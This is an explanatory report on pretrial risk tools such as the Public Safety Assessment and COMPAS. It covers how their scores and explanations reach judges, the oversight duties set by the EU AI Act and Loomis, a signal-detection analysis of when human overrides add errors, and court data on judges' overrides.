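# What makes a human overseer competent to check algorithmic recommendations and their explanations in court

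## How a risk score and its explanation reach a judge

A pretrial risk tool turns facts about an arrested person into a score that estimates how likely they are to miss a court hearing or be arrested again if a judge releases them before trial. These tools spread through American courts during the 2010s, as states looked for alternatives to cash bail. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 survey in which about two-thirds of responding counties used one. Courts use similar tools at sentencing and in parole decisions. A person normally makes the final decision, and the law usually relies on them to catch the tool's mistakes. It is still unclear how much knowledge, information, authority and time this requires, and most of the evidence comes from simple scoring tools in the United States.

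An overseer is anyone whose job includes checking a tool or its outputs. Judges, pretrial officers, court experts and auditors are all overseers.

### From arrest to score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), developed by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, is one of the best-known pretrial tools. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the initiative that helps courts implement it, reports that researchers built it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions and then tested it on more than 500,000. Staff complete it without an interview, using nine facts from court and police records: the person's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending at the time of arrest, and six items about past convictions, missed hearings and sentences to incarceration.

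Each fact carries a small whole number of points. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judging, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that the points appear to come from logistic regression, with the results rounded to make scoring easy. Logistic regression is a standard method for estimating how much each fact raises the odds of an outcome. The PSA adds up the points three times, once for each outcome it predicts: missing court, any new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence.

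The table applies the points in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) to an invented defendant, a 24-year-old man arrested for shoplifting. He has one other case still open and one earlier misdemeanour conviction, and he missed a hearing last year. His record shows no felony, violent conviction or sentence to incarceration. A dash means the fact does not count towards that outcome.

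| Fact | His answer | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 24 | – | 0 (2 if 22 or younger) | – |
| Current charge violent | No | – | – | 0 (2 if yes, 3 if also 20 or younger) |
| Charge pending at arrest | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | Yes | 1* | 1 | 1* |
| Prior felony conviction | No | * | 0 | * |
| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
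| Missed hearings, past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed hearing, older | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total** | | **4 of 7** | **5 of 13** | **2 of 7** |

*For these two outcomes the PSA gives a single point for any prior conviction, misdemeanour or felony.

Fixed rules then convert the point totals into what the judge sees. Three or four missed-court points become a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6, and five or six new-arrest points also become a 4. He gets a 4 on both scales and no violence flag, because the flag requires at least four points and he has fewer.

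Anyone with the nine answers and the published sheet can reproduce that result and see how much a mistake in the records would change it. If a database listed his one missed hearing twice, his missed-court total would rise from 4 to 6 and his score from 4 to 5. A 22-year-old man with the same record would get a 5 for new arrest.

### From score to recommendation

The scores are separate from the recommendation, which is the level of release or supervision that a jurisdiction attaches to a pair of scores, such as two 4s. The recommendation comes from a second document, a grid with the missed-court score along one side and the new-arrest score along the other. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* leaves the contents of the grid to a local team that usually includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, pretrial staff and police. The team weighs state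 law, the supervision the county can afford and how much risk it considers tolerable.

The shoplifting defendant would get different recommendations in New Jersey and New Orleans because each place chose its own grid, even though the nine facts and the arithmetic behind his scores are the same. In New Jersey, officers first check a list of charges that lead to stricter treatment whatever the scores. None applies to him, so they go to the grid. New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) puts his two scores of 4 at monitoring level 2, which means one phone call and one meeting a month. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* (undated) puts the same scores at risk level 4 of 5, "intensive supervision", with two calls and two meetings a month.

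Jurisdictions disagree even about whether the scores should bear on detention. In New Jersey, a 6 on either scale produces "No Release Recommended" if the charge makes the person legally eligible for detention. The PSA's rules of use, in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022), advise against ever including detention in a matrix. Judges in Multnomah County, Oregon, which adopted the PSA in June 2023, use the scores only to decide how closely to monitor someone they have already chosen to release, according to *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026), a study of the tool's accuracy there.

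The two scores and the flag come from statistics, but the grid is local policy. The statistical part also involves some policy, because someone has to decide which offences count as violent. In Multnomah County, a working group of judges, lawyers, victims' advocates and community representatives drew up that list. A judge who thinks the New Orleans recommendation is too harsh for a shoplifter may accept the prediction and object only to the policy, which colleagues wrote.

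### Who handles the report, and what each can check

A pretrial officer, employed by the court or the county, gathers the records and enters the answers. Software calculates the results because the rules of use forbid scoring by hand. The rules also forbid any change to the weights and require the report to show all nine answers beside the three results. In Multnomah County, the officer then looks up the monitoring level in the grid and writes it into the report as a recommendation.

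The report goes next to the lawyers. NACDL's *The New Jersey Pretrial Justice Manual* (2016), written when New Jersey was about to adopt the PSA, told defence lawyers to check the report for accuracy and to look for explanations behind any damaging factor. A prosecutor can argue that the scores understate the danger and ask for detention. The judge hears both sides and decides. A decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override.

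All of this is case-level review, which means checking one output in one person's case before a decision. Some checks are clerical, such as whether the defendant is an adult booked into jail on a new charge (the group the PSA was built for) and whether the missed hearing was really his. Other checks depend on private information, meaning facts available to the judge but not included in the tool's inputs. The PSA doesn't use information about jobs, housing or family. It accounts for whether the charge is violent but not for how serious it is otherwise, so a person with no record accused of a first-degree violent offence will score very low. Many local teams add charge rules to the matrix for that reason.

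Private information can mislead as well as help. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish case-specific facts that a database lacks, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo, from a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own tiredness, which they call noise. Both reach the judge in the same few minutes, with nothing to show which is which.

### How well the scores predict

Researchers usually grade risk tools by their AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that a randomly chosen released person who missed court received a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not, with a tie counting as half. A coin toss would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would have an AUC of 1. Desmarais and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the range of AUCs in that review as 0.64 to 0.73. These tools therefore put such a pair in the right order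 about two times in three.

The two main Multnomah County results are close to the bottom of that range. Lovins and Magnuson followed 7,077 people whose cases had closed and found an AUC of 0.633 for missed court appearances and 0.658 for new arrests. For people facing felony charges, both figures were below 0.6. The figures are a safer guide than the labels researchers give them, which vary. The 11-study review called its findings "good to excellent", while the scale in the Multnomah study rates anything from 0.64 to 0.70 as "moderate".

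Researchers and advocates disagree about whether a tool with an AUC of 0.65 is good enough to use. In *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) argue that such tools should be compared with a judge who skims a file unaided, and that statistical prediction generally beats human judgement on such tasks. Critics such as the Pretrial Justice Institute, which once supported the tools, call the predictions very weak guesses built on records that reflect unequal policing. The AUC cannot settle this dispute because it measures the tool alone, not the decisions judges make with it.

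The AUC also doesn't measure whether a tool's risk estimates are accurate, which a judge needs to know. It depends only on the order in which the tool ranks people, so doubling everyone's estimated risk would leave it unchanged. Calibration measures how well the estimates match actual outcomes. Among people to whom a well-calibrated tool gives a 10 per cent risk, about 10 per cent go on to have the outcome. Few validation studies report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. The PSA prints a score from 1 to 6 instead of a percentage, and the risk that a score represents may differ between counties, so it has to be worked out locally. In Multnomah County, about 35 per cent of people with a missed-court score of 4 missed a hearing, and about 26 per cent of those with a new-arrest score of 4 were booked into jail again.

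Without such figures, a judge has to guess the probability behind a label such as "high risk." *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (Moore, Gill et al., 2025) cites research in which mock jurors who saw such labels greatly overestimated that probability.

A wrong prediction is also hard to spot in a single case because the score stands for a percentage. Suppose the judge releases the shoplifting defendant and he attends every hearing. That does not show his score of 4 was wrong, because on the Multnomah figures nearly two-thirds of people with that score do the same. A missed hearing would have been consistent with the score too. If the judge had detained him, nobody would ever learn what he would have done. Any outcome also comes weeks or months after the hearing at which the overseer was supposed to catch the error. At that hearing, an overseer can find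 a wrong input or a relevant fact that the tool lacks, but cannot tell from the file whether 35 per cent was the right number for people like him.

That second kind of error calls for a system-level audit, which checks a tool's accuracy, error rates and use across many cases. An audit of the violence flag in Multnomah County found that 10.1 per cent of flagged people had a new arrest for a violent offence, compared with 5.8 per cent of the rest. The flag's AUC was 0.524, barely better than chance. A judge who saw the flag one case at a time would have been very unlikely to notice how weak it was, even over years. The county had already decided to keep the flag out of the reports that judges receive, and the audit supported that decision.

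Audits also become outdated. Moore and colleagues note that a new diversion programme can lower defendants' actual risk while the tool still predicts from older data. They also note that California requires an audit of pretrial tools every three years. The PSA's rules of use recommend a local validation before the tool goes live or, if that is impossible, after one year, and another every few years.

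### What counts as an explanation

An explanation is information, supplied with a tool's output, about why the tool produced it. The simplest kind is a list of factors, which every PSA report contains. It lets a defence lawyer see that the tool counted a missed hearing, and dispute it. The reader also needs the weights to see how much each factor mattered. In the shoplifting case, the weights show that the open charge alone supplied three of the five new-arrest points, more than the defendant's conviction and missed hearing together. Some agencies publish both the factors and the weights. CJA's *Updating the Data* (2026) links to an online version of New York City's eight-factor tool that explains the scoring and reasoning behind each factor.

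A counterfactual explanation is a statement of which small change in the inputs would have changed the output. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, set out the usual formal definition. If x is the person's actual data and f is the tool, the method looks for the altered data x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

where y′ is some other output and d measures how far the altered data lie from the real data. With only nine factors a computer can simply try every change. For the shoplifting defendant under New Jersey's grid, one counterfactual reads: with no open case, he would have had monitoring level 1 instead of level 2. Another reads: with a second recent missed hearing, level 3. These statements describe the score and the local grid together, so the same edit gives a different answer elsewhere. In New Orleans, removing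 the open case would take him from risk level 4 down to level 2. The idea is that an overseer who sees how easily a recommendation tips will know how far to lean on it, though the eight judges to whom Yacoby and colleagues showed such statements did not change their decisions.

The fourth kind of explanation is written reasons, a few sentences by a person or software on why this output fits this defendant. They are the closest to what judges themselves write, and the hardest to verify. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what drove the output. The PSA's points are always faithful because they are the whole calculation, but written reasons may not be, even when they are fluent.

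Most tools now in use rely on calculations about as simple as the PSA's. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most deployed instruments use older statistical formulas, and they found only one working system in this field that uses more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. COMPAS, another widely debated risk tool, seems similarly simple, since outside researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum, but the company behind it publishes little about how it works.

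Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are newer to court work, where they are used for tasks such as summarising documents and helping to assemble drafts. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in October 2026, commits the judiciary of England and Wales to adopting AI that supports judicial decisions without replacing them. A summary has no table of points behind it, but a judge can immediately compare it with the original document, which is not possible with a forecast. Findings about how people check risk scores may therefore apply only partly to summaries and drafts.

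### Following advice for the wrong reasons

Researchers have named two ways an overseer can mishandle advice even when it comes with a good explanation. One is automation bias, which means following automated advice when other available information shows, or should show, that it is wrong. A judge would show this bias if the report on the shoplifting defendant listed two missed hearings, his lawyer gave the judge court records proving there was only one, and the judge ordered the stricter monitoring anyway because the report recommended it.

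Selective adherence means following advice when it fits what one already believes about a case or a group, and ignoring it otherwise. A judge might cite a score of 4 to justify strict conditions for a defendant who seems untrustworthy, then ignore the same score for one who makes a better impression. Each decision looks reasonable by itself, and the pattern appears only when many cases are compared. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), an interview study of judges in four large American criminal courts, found that they invoked scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive conditions. This fits the definition only loosely, because the study attributes the behavior to heavy caseloads, legal duties and public scrutiny more than to beliefs about particular defendants.

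## What the law and theory require of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU provision that names a cognitive bias. In the United States, Wisconsin's highest court lets judges consider risk scores at sentencing if written warnings come with them, and a federal committee has drafted but not adopted a rule that would make lawyers prove AI evidence reliable. None of these texts sets a standard for how many errors a reviewer should catch. Simple arithmetic can supply one, and it is harder to meet than the legal wording suggests.

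### The abilities the AI Act lists

The Act divides the work between two parties. The provider, usually the company that built the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer, in this case a court or the agency that runs the tool for it, chooses those people. Article 14(4) requires the provider to deliver the system in a form that enables them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

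- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation or stop it.

Suppose a European court used a tool like the PSA. Item (a) would include knowing that such tools rank a pair of defendants correctly only about two times in three. Item (c) would include knowing what share of local people with a score of 4 go on to miss a hearing. Item (d) would be the power to order lighter monitoring than the grid gives. A stop button makes little sense for a score that software calculates once, before the hearing.

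Article 26(2) covers the deployer, which must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support".

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* gives a new date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which cover the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including criminal proceedings. Lawmakers made the change in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards for showing companies how to comply were late. The regulation also softened a separate duty that covers all AI systems. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI, and now must take measures to support that understanding.

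The Act may also not cover the simplest tools. Laux and Ruschemeier think the credit score sold by SCHUFA, a German company, probably falls outside the Act's definition of AI. A fixed scoring sheet with nine facts and whole-number points might fall outside it too. If so, the Act's description of a competent overseer, which is the most detailed in law, would not apply to the kind of tool researchers have studied most.

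### What the European text leaves open

Articles 14 and 26 set no syllabus, qualification, minimum number of hours or acceptable error rate. Article 14(5) comes closest to a numerical standard. When a system identifies someone from biometric data, such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for the police. The Act has no similar rule for risk scores.

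Another problem is that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls expressly on the provider alone. Laux and Ruschemeier list causes of this bias that psychologists have proposed, including tiredness, workload, task difficulty, training, screen design and whether the person has to answer for the result. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the court controls nearly everything else, including how many cases a judge hears in a morning. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts and other deployers should share the duty, because defining "necessary competence" in Article 26 requires looking at what Article 14 expects the person to do.

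Laux and Ruschemeier also expect some providers to treat a notice in the manual as enough to meet the duty. They argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, a provider should have to show that its measures work. This reading is reasonable but would be difficult to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision does not prove bias, since even a careful judge will sometimes follow a wrong recommendation. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that expert witnesses could instead examine the conditions of review, for example by checking time stamps for decisions made too quickly for anyone to have read the file.

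An expert would also need to know what the right decision was. In legal proceedings, they argue, the only test of an outcome is another legal proceeding, such as an appeal. This is more true of sentencing than of pretrial predictions, because the court records whether a released defendant appears. But if the judge detains a defendant, no one can observe whether that person would have appeared.

Formal compliance may not settle whether a person made the decision. In a case about SCHUFA's credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can count as an automated decision if the bank's later choice depends decisively on it, even when a bank employee has full power to choose otherwise. The case concerned credit, and separate EU data rules cover criminal prosecutions. Still, the court considered how much the employee's power mattered in practice, which Articles 14 and 26 do not directly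 test.

### *State v. Loomis* and its written warnings

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide whether a judge may consider a risk score when the defendant cannot inspect how the tool calculated it. Eric Loomis was charged over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this denied him due process because the company that made COMPAS treated the weights as a trade secret, so he couldn't challenge them, and because the score described a group of people instead of him. He also objected that the tool took account of his sex.

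The court upheld the sentence but limited what judges may do with a score. It may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge has to give other reasons that would support the sentence without it. Any pre-sentence report that contains COMPAS scores must also warn the judge of five things:

- the company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
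- some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody had yet completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population;
- the company designed the tool for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

All five warnings are about the tool in general. A judge who reads them learns to be wary, but not which scores are wrong. Only the warning about minority offenders suggests which way the errors might run. The ruling did not require any training, although Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. The warnings rest on the same idea as Article 14(4)(b), that a person who knows about a danger will guard against it. Researchers have since tested warnings of this kind in an experiment.

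### A federal rule on AI evidence that has stalled

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a party who calls an expert must show that the expert's methods are reliable, including any AI the expert used. The rule has a gap when nobody calls an expert. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. No federal rule squarely prevents this, according to his abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026).

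The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to close the gap. In May 2025 the committee voted 8–1 to publish the draft for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Some commenters saw no problem yet to solve, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties in criminal cases were already presenting AI output without an expert. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule but decided not to advance it, according to its chair's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026).

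Rule 707 is therefore not in force and may never be. The new version would need another round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that it could not take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

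Adoption would not directly change how judges use pretrial scores. The Federal Rules of Evidence mostly do not apply to bail hearings or sentencing, the draft concerns evidence at trial, and state courts have their own rules. It is useful here because the committee spelled out what a judge should ask about an AI system:

- Do the data behind the system represent the people in this case?
- Has anyone validated it in similar circumstances?
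- Does it keep records that would let someone reproduce or audit the output?
- Have independent evaluators tested it, and can the other side get access to it?
- Has the other side received enough information about how and why it works?

Almost all of these questions call for a system-level audit, and the draft does not require a judge to answer them from one defendant's file. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to bring an expert to explain the system, and would have to give the other side notice so that it could respond. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the judge should usually exclude the evidence, unless an expert can show through validation studies that the system rarely errs. COMPAS would have had trouble meeting these requirements when the Wisconsin court considered it, because its weights were secret and it had not been validated locally. The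 PSA would do better, at least in counties that have validated it.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing the risks of using a system. They argue that an overseer can do this only with enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, control over their own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. The first three are close to what philosophers usually require before they hold someone morally responsible for an outcome. If a court denies a judge any of those three, it is hard to see why the judge should take the blame for the tool's error.

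In the shoplifting case, access to the facts means the nine answers, the weights, local outcome figures and the court record that would show whether the defendant missed a hearing. Power means the judge can depart from the grid. A judge can have both and still fail the third condition by approving the fortieth recommendation of the day without reading it.

An overseer's intentions are easier to overlook than knowledge, power or self-control. Newspapers report the arrest of someone a judge released, but nobody can identify a detained person who would have come back to court. A judge who wants above all to avoid such reports may understand the tool perfectly and still use it badly, by following high scores and ignoring low ones. The European list covers knowledge in items (a) and (c), power in (d) and (e), and one threat to self-control in (b), but it doesn't cover intentions. Training and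 better explanations would not fill that gap, because what they add is knowledge.

The conditions can also be met to different degrees, and Sterz and colleagues do not say what degree would be enough for a court to consider them met. Treating the overseer as a detector of errors and counting the results helps to set that threshold.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer et al., 2024) applies signal detection theory, a standard way of measuring how well people notice something faint or ambiguous. The theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, which is how readily the reviewer calls something an error when unsure. A count of overrides mixes the two.

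Two rates describe the result. The hit rate, *h*, is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overrides by mistake. Let *e* be the share of the tool's recommendations that are wrong, and suppose there are only two options, so that overriding a wrong recommendation always produces a right decision and the reverse. Errors after review then come from two sources, the wrong recommendations that the reviewer missed and the right ones that the reviewer spoiled:

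errors after review = *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without review, the error rate is simply *e*. Review therefore reduces errors only if

*h* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

A reviewer who is three times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one can still increase the number of errors. If 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer with a hit rate of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent corrects 12 of the wrong ones but also overrides 16 of the 80 right ones, which raises the number of errors from 20 to 24.

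This happens because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by four to one, so the hit rate has to be more than four times the false-alarm rate for the reviewer to do more good than harm. With a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, this reviewer would have to catch more than 80 per cent of the errors. The same condition means that more than half of all overrides must be correct, but here only 12 out of 28 are.

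A more accurate tool is harder to improve on. If 10 per cent of its recommendations are wrong, a reviewer's overrides reduce errors only when the hit rate is more than nine times the false-alarm rate. If 40 per cent are wrong, the hit rate need only be more than one and a half times the false-alarm rate, and the same reviewer would cut errors from 40 to 28 per 100 recommendations. Competence in this sense depends on the tool as well as the person, so a judge whose overrides helped with one tool could do harm with a more accurate replacement.

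The threshold for overriding matters as much as skill. Signal detection theory usually measures sensitivity as

*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A reviewer who cannot tell right from wrong has equal hit and false-alarm rates and a *d′* of zero. The reviewer in the example has a *d′* of about 1.1. The table keeps that skill fixed, under the theory's simplest assumptions, and changes only how readily the reviewer overrides.

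| Readiness to override | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Only when very sure | 24% | 3.5% | 5 | 3 | 18 |
| As in the example | 60% | 20% | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| Whenever in doubt | 80% | 40% | 16 | 32 | 36 |

Eighteen is about the best this reviewer can do. To reach it, the reviewer has to override 7 or 8 recommendations in 100 instead of 28, and leave three-quarters of the tool's errors uncorrected. To do better, the reviewer would need greater sensitivity, which has to come from information that distinguishes wrong recommendations from right ones, such as a court record showing that a missed hearing was someone else's.

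A general warning of the kind *Loomis* requires gives the reviewer no such information. If it has any effect, it most likely makes the judge more willing to override all recommendations, which moves the judge down the table. Laux and Ruschemeier raise a similar worry about the AI Act. The Act names automation bias, which lowers the hit rate, but not algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is the more accurate adviser, which raises the false-alarm rate. A provider anxious to comply could display so many warnings about its own product that overseers override too often. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the drafters may have accepted this risk because they preferred human mistakes to a transfer of power to machines, a preference that the people affected by those mistakes might not share.

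None of these figures can be interpreted until someone decides what counts as a wrong recommendation. For accuracy, that could be a missed hearing after a recommendation to release. Unfairness is harder to define. Laux and Ruschemeier relay an example from Langer and colleagues in which an employer's software invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below a common 80 per cent threshold, so a reviewer applying that threshold should report an error. But inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so another reviewer might reasonably see no unfairness. Two reviewers who use different definitions will have different hit rates on the same cases, even if they notice the same things.

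### When one mistake is worse than the other

The calculation so far gives every error the same weight. Most people would say that jailing someone who would have come to court is worse than releasing someone who then misses a hearing. Suppose 40 of the 100 recommendations are to detain and 60 are to release, with 10 wrong in each group, and the reviewer's two rates are the same as before. The last column counts each wrongful detention as five errors, a number chosen only for illustration.

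| | Wrongful detentions | Wrongful releases | Total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Review of every recommendation | 14 | 10 | 24 | 80 |
| Review of detention recommendations only | 4 | 16 | 20 | 36 |

Reviewing everything makes matters worse on either count, because the reviewer wrongly overrides 10 sound recommendations to release and those people go to jail. Reviewing only the recommendations to detain leaves the plain total at 20 but cuts wrongful detentions from 10 to 4. With a weight of *w* on wrongful detention, overriding recommendations to detain is worthwhile if

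*w* × *h* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

where *e* is now the error rate among those recommendations alone. For recommendations to release, the weight moves to the other side:

*h* × *e* > *w* × *f* × (1 − *e*)

A judge who considers wrongful detention worse than wrongful release should override recommendations to detain on fairly weak evidence, and recommendations to release only on very strong evidence. A single override rate, or even a single rate of correct overrides, would not show whether the judge was doing this. How much weight to give each kind of error is a moral and political choice that no validation study can settle, and neither the AI Act nor *Loomis* specifies it.

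Real courts are messier than the example. Many grids offer several levels of monitoring, and an override can replace one wrong level with another.

### Whether oversight rules make bad tools acceptable

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies. He argues that laws relying on human review can do more harm than having no such safeguard. Some of the policies, such as the EU's data protection law, restrict decisions based solely on automated processing. Canada requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that its agencies make using facial recognition.

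Green argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them, and that lawmakers cause further problems by assuming they can. If a reviewer's presence makes a tool acceptable, an agency can adopt a flawed tool without fixing it. The public gets a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer. *Loomis* fits this account well. The court allowed a tool that it could not fully examine, and it relied heavily on the fact that the judge, who could not examine the tool either, kept the final say.

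The worked example supports part of Green's first step, since a reviewer can be fairly perceptive and still add errors. But it also shows that the result depends on the tool, the reviewer's information and the threshold for overriding. Evidence that people usually fail under current conditions does not prove that they must fail under better ones. Laux and Ruschemeier want to improve those conditions by having the AI Act's technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with it. Their proposal would answer Green only if regulators could tell real oversight from nominal oversight, and their own account of the difficulties of proof gives reason to doubt that.

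The test above is whether a reviewer improves on following the tool every time. Defenders of risk tools, such as Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, instead compare the tools with a judge working unaided. If that judge would make 30 errors in 100 cases, and the judge and tool together make 24, the combination is an improvement, even though the tool alone would make fewer. Green accepts that algorithms can predict more accurately and consistently than public servants, and does not propose banning them. He objects to agencies assuming, without checking, that the combination works.

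There are good reasons to keep a judge in charge of detention that do not depend on how accurate the judge is. In most legal systems, only a person appointed by the state can give judgment in its name, and a defendant can address that person, demand reasons and appeal. These reasons do not justify telling defendants that the judge will catch the tool's mistakes, a promise that Green attacks.

Green's second step is harder to test. A survey of policies can show that lawmakers treat human review as a condition for using algorithms, but not how many agencies would have rejected a poor tool if human review had not been an option. Some might have bought it anyway and used it without review. Green's proposed remedy does not depend on the answer. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to publish evidence that the tool improves human decisions and that the planned oversight works, and then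 win public approval. Before any defendant receives a score, a county court would therefore have to estimate how often its judges' overrides are right.

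## Court records: when judges override risk tools and whether they are right

To find out how often its judges' overrides are right, a court can start with its own files. These record what the tool recommended, what the judge decided and, if the judge released the defendant, whether that person came back to court. Detained defendants have no such outcome. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which cases get an outcome, or "label".

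The table shows which outcomes are missing. Its figures come from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city.

| Tool recommends | Judge decides | Share of cases with that recommendation | Outcome in the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 88% | Any missed hearing or new arrest |
| Release | Detain (override) | 12% | None |
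| Detain | Release (override) | 54% | Any missed hearing or new arrest |
| Detain | Detain | 46% | None |

Judges overrode 18 per cent of all recommendations. Researchers can check the lenient overrides against what defendants did after release, but they can't check the harsh ones this way because they never see what a detained defendant would have done if released.

Ignoring the missing outcomes for detained defendants would give a misleading answer. If judges are good at spotting dangerous people with low scores, they will detain them, and the low scorers they release will make the tool look more accurate than it is. Guessing the missing outcomes is also unreliable. Angelova and colleagues assumed first that every detained defendant would have behaved well, and then that every one would have missed court or had a new arrest. The share of judges who did worse than the tool ranged from 0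 to 98 per cent, depending on the assumption.

### How random assignment fills the gap

The study covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges worked on a rota, so a defendant's judge depended on the time of arrest, not the facts of the case. Each judge therefore saw roughly the same mix of defendants, but some released just over 70 per cent of them and others more than 95 per cent.

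A judge who released everyone would solve the problem, because that judge's files would have no missing outcomes and, given the random assignment, the results would apply to the other judges' defendants too. There was no such judge, so the researchers estimated the rate of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, that one would have seen. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people released, drew a straight line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent. For example, if judges who release 80 per cent of defendants see a misconduct rate of 16 per cent, and judges who release 90 per cent see 15 per cent, the line gives 14 per cent for releasing everyone. In the real data it gave 14.7 per cent.

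The researchers repeated this for each cut-off on the tool's scale, using only people who scored at or below it. That gave them the misconduct rate the court would have seen if it had released all of those people and nobody else.

The last step compares each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 80 per cent of defendants, the researchers took the 80 per cent with the lowest scores and estimated how that group would have behaved. The measure is

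Δ = *M*(judge) − *M*(tool at the judge's release rate)

where *M* is the misconduct rate among the people released. A judge who is simply stricter than the tool's designers, but ranks defendants in the same order, gets a Δ of zero. A positive Δ means that the judge released riskier people than the tool would have, and a negative Δ means safer people.

This approach separates a judge's ability to tell defendants apart from the judge's willingness to release them, much as signal detection theory separates sensitivity from readiness to override. It pools all of a judge's decisions, so it does not give a hit rate or false-alarm rate for the overrides.

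### Most judges did worse than the tool

About 90 per cent of the judges had a higher misconduct rate than the tool would have had at the same release rate, and about 10 per cent had a lower one. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. The method depends on extending a line beyond most of the data, so the researchers also tried a more cautious version, in which they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the extremes for everyone else. At least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the tool.

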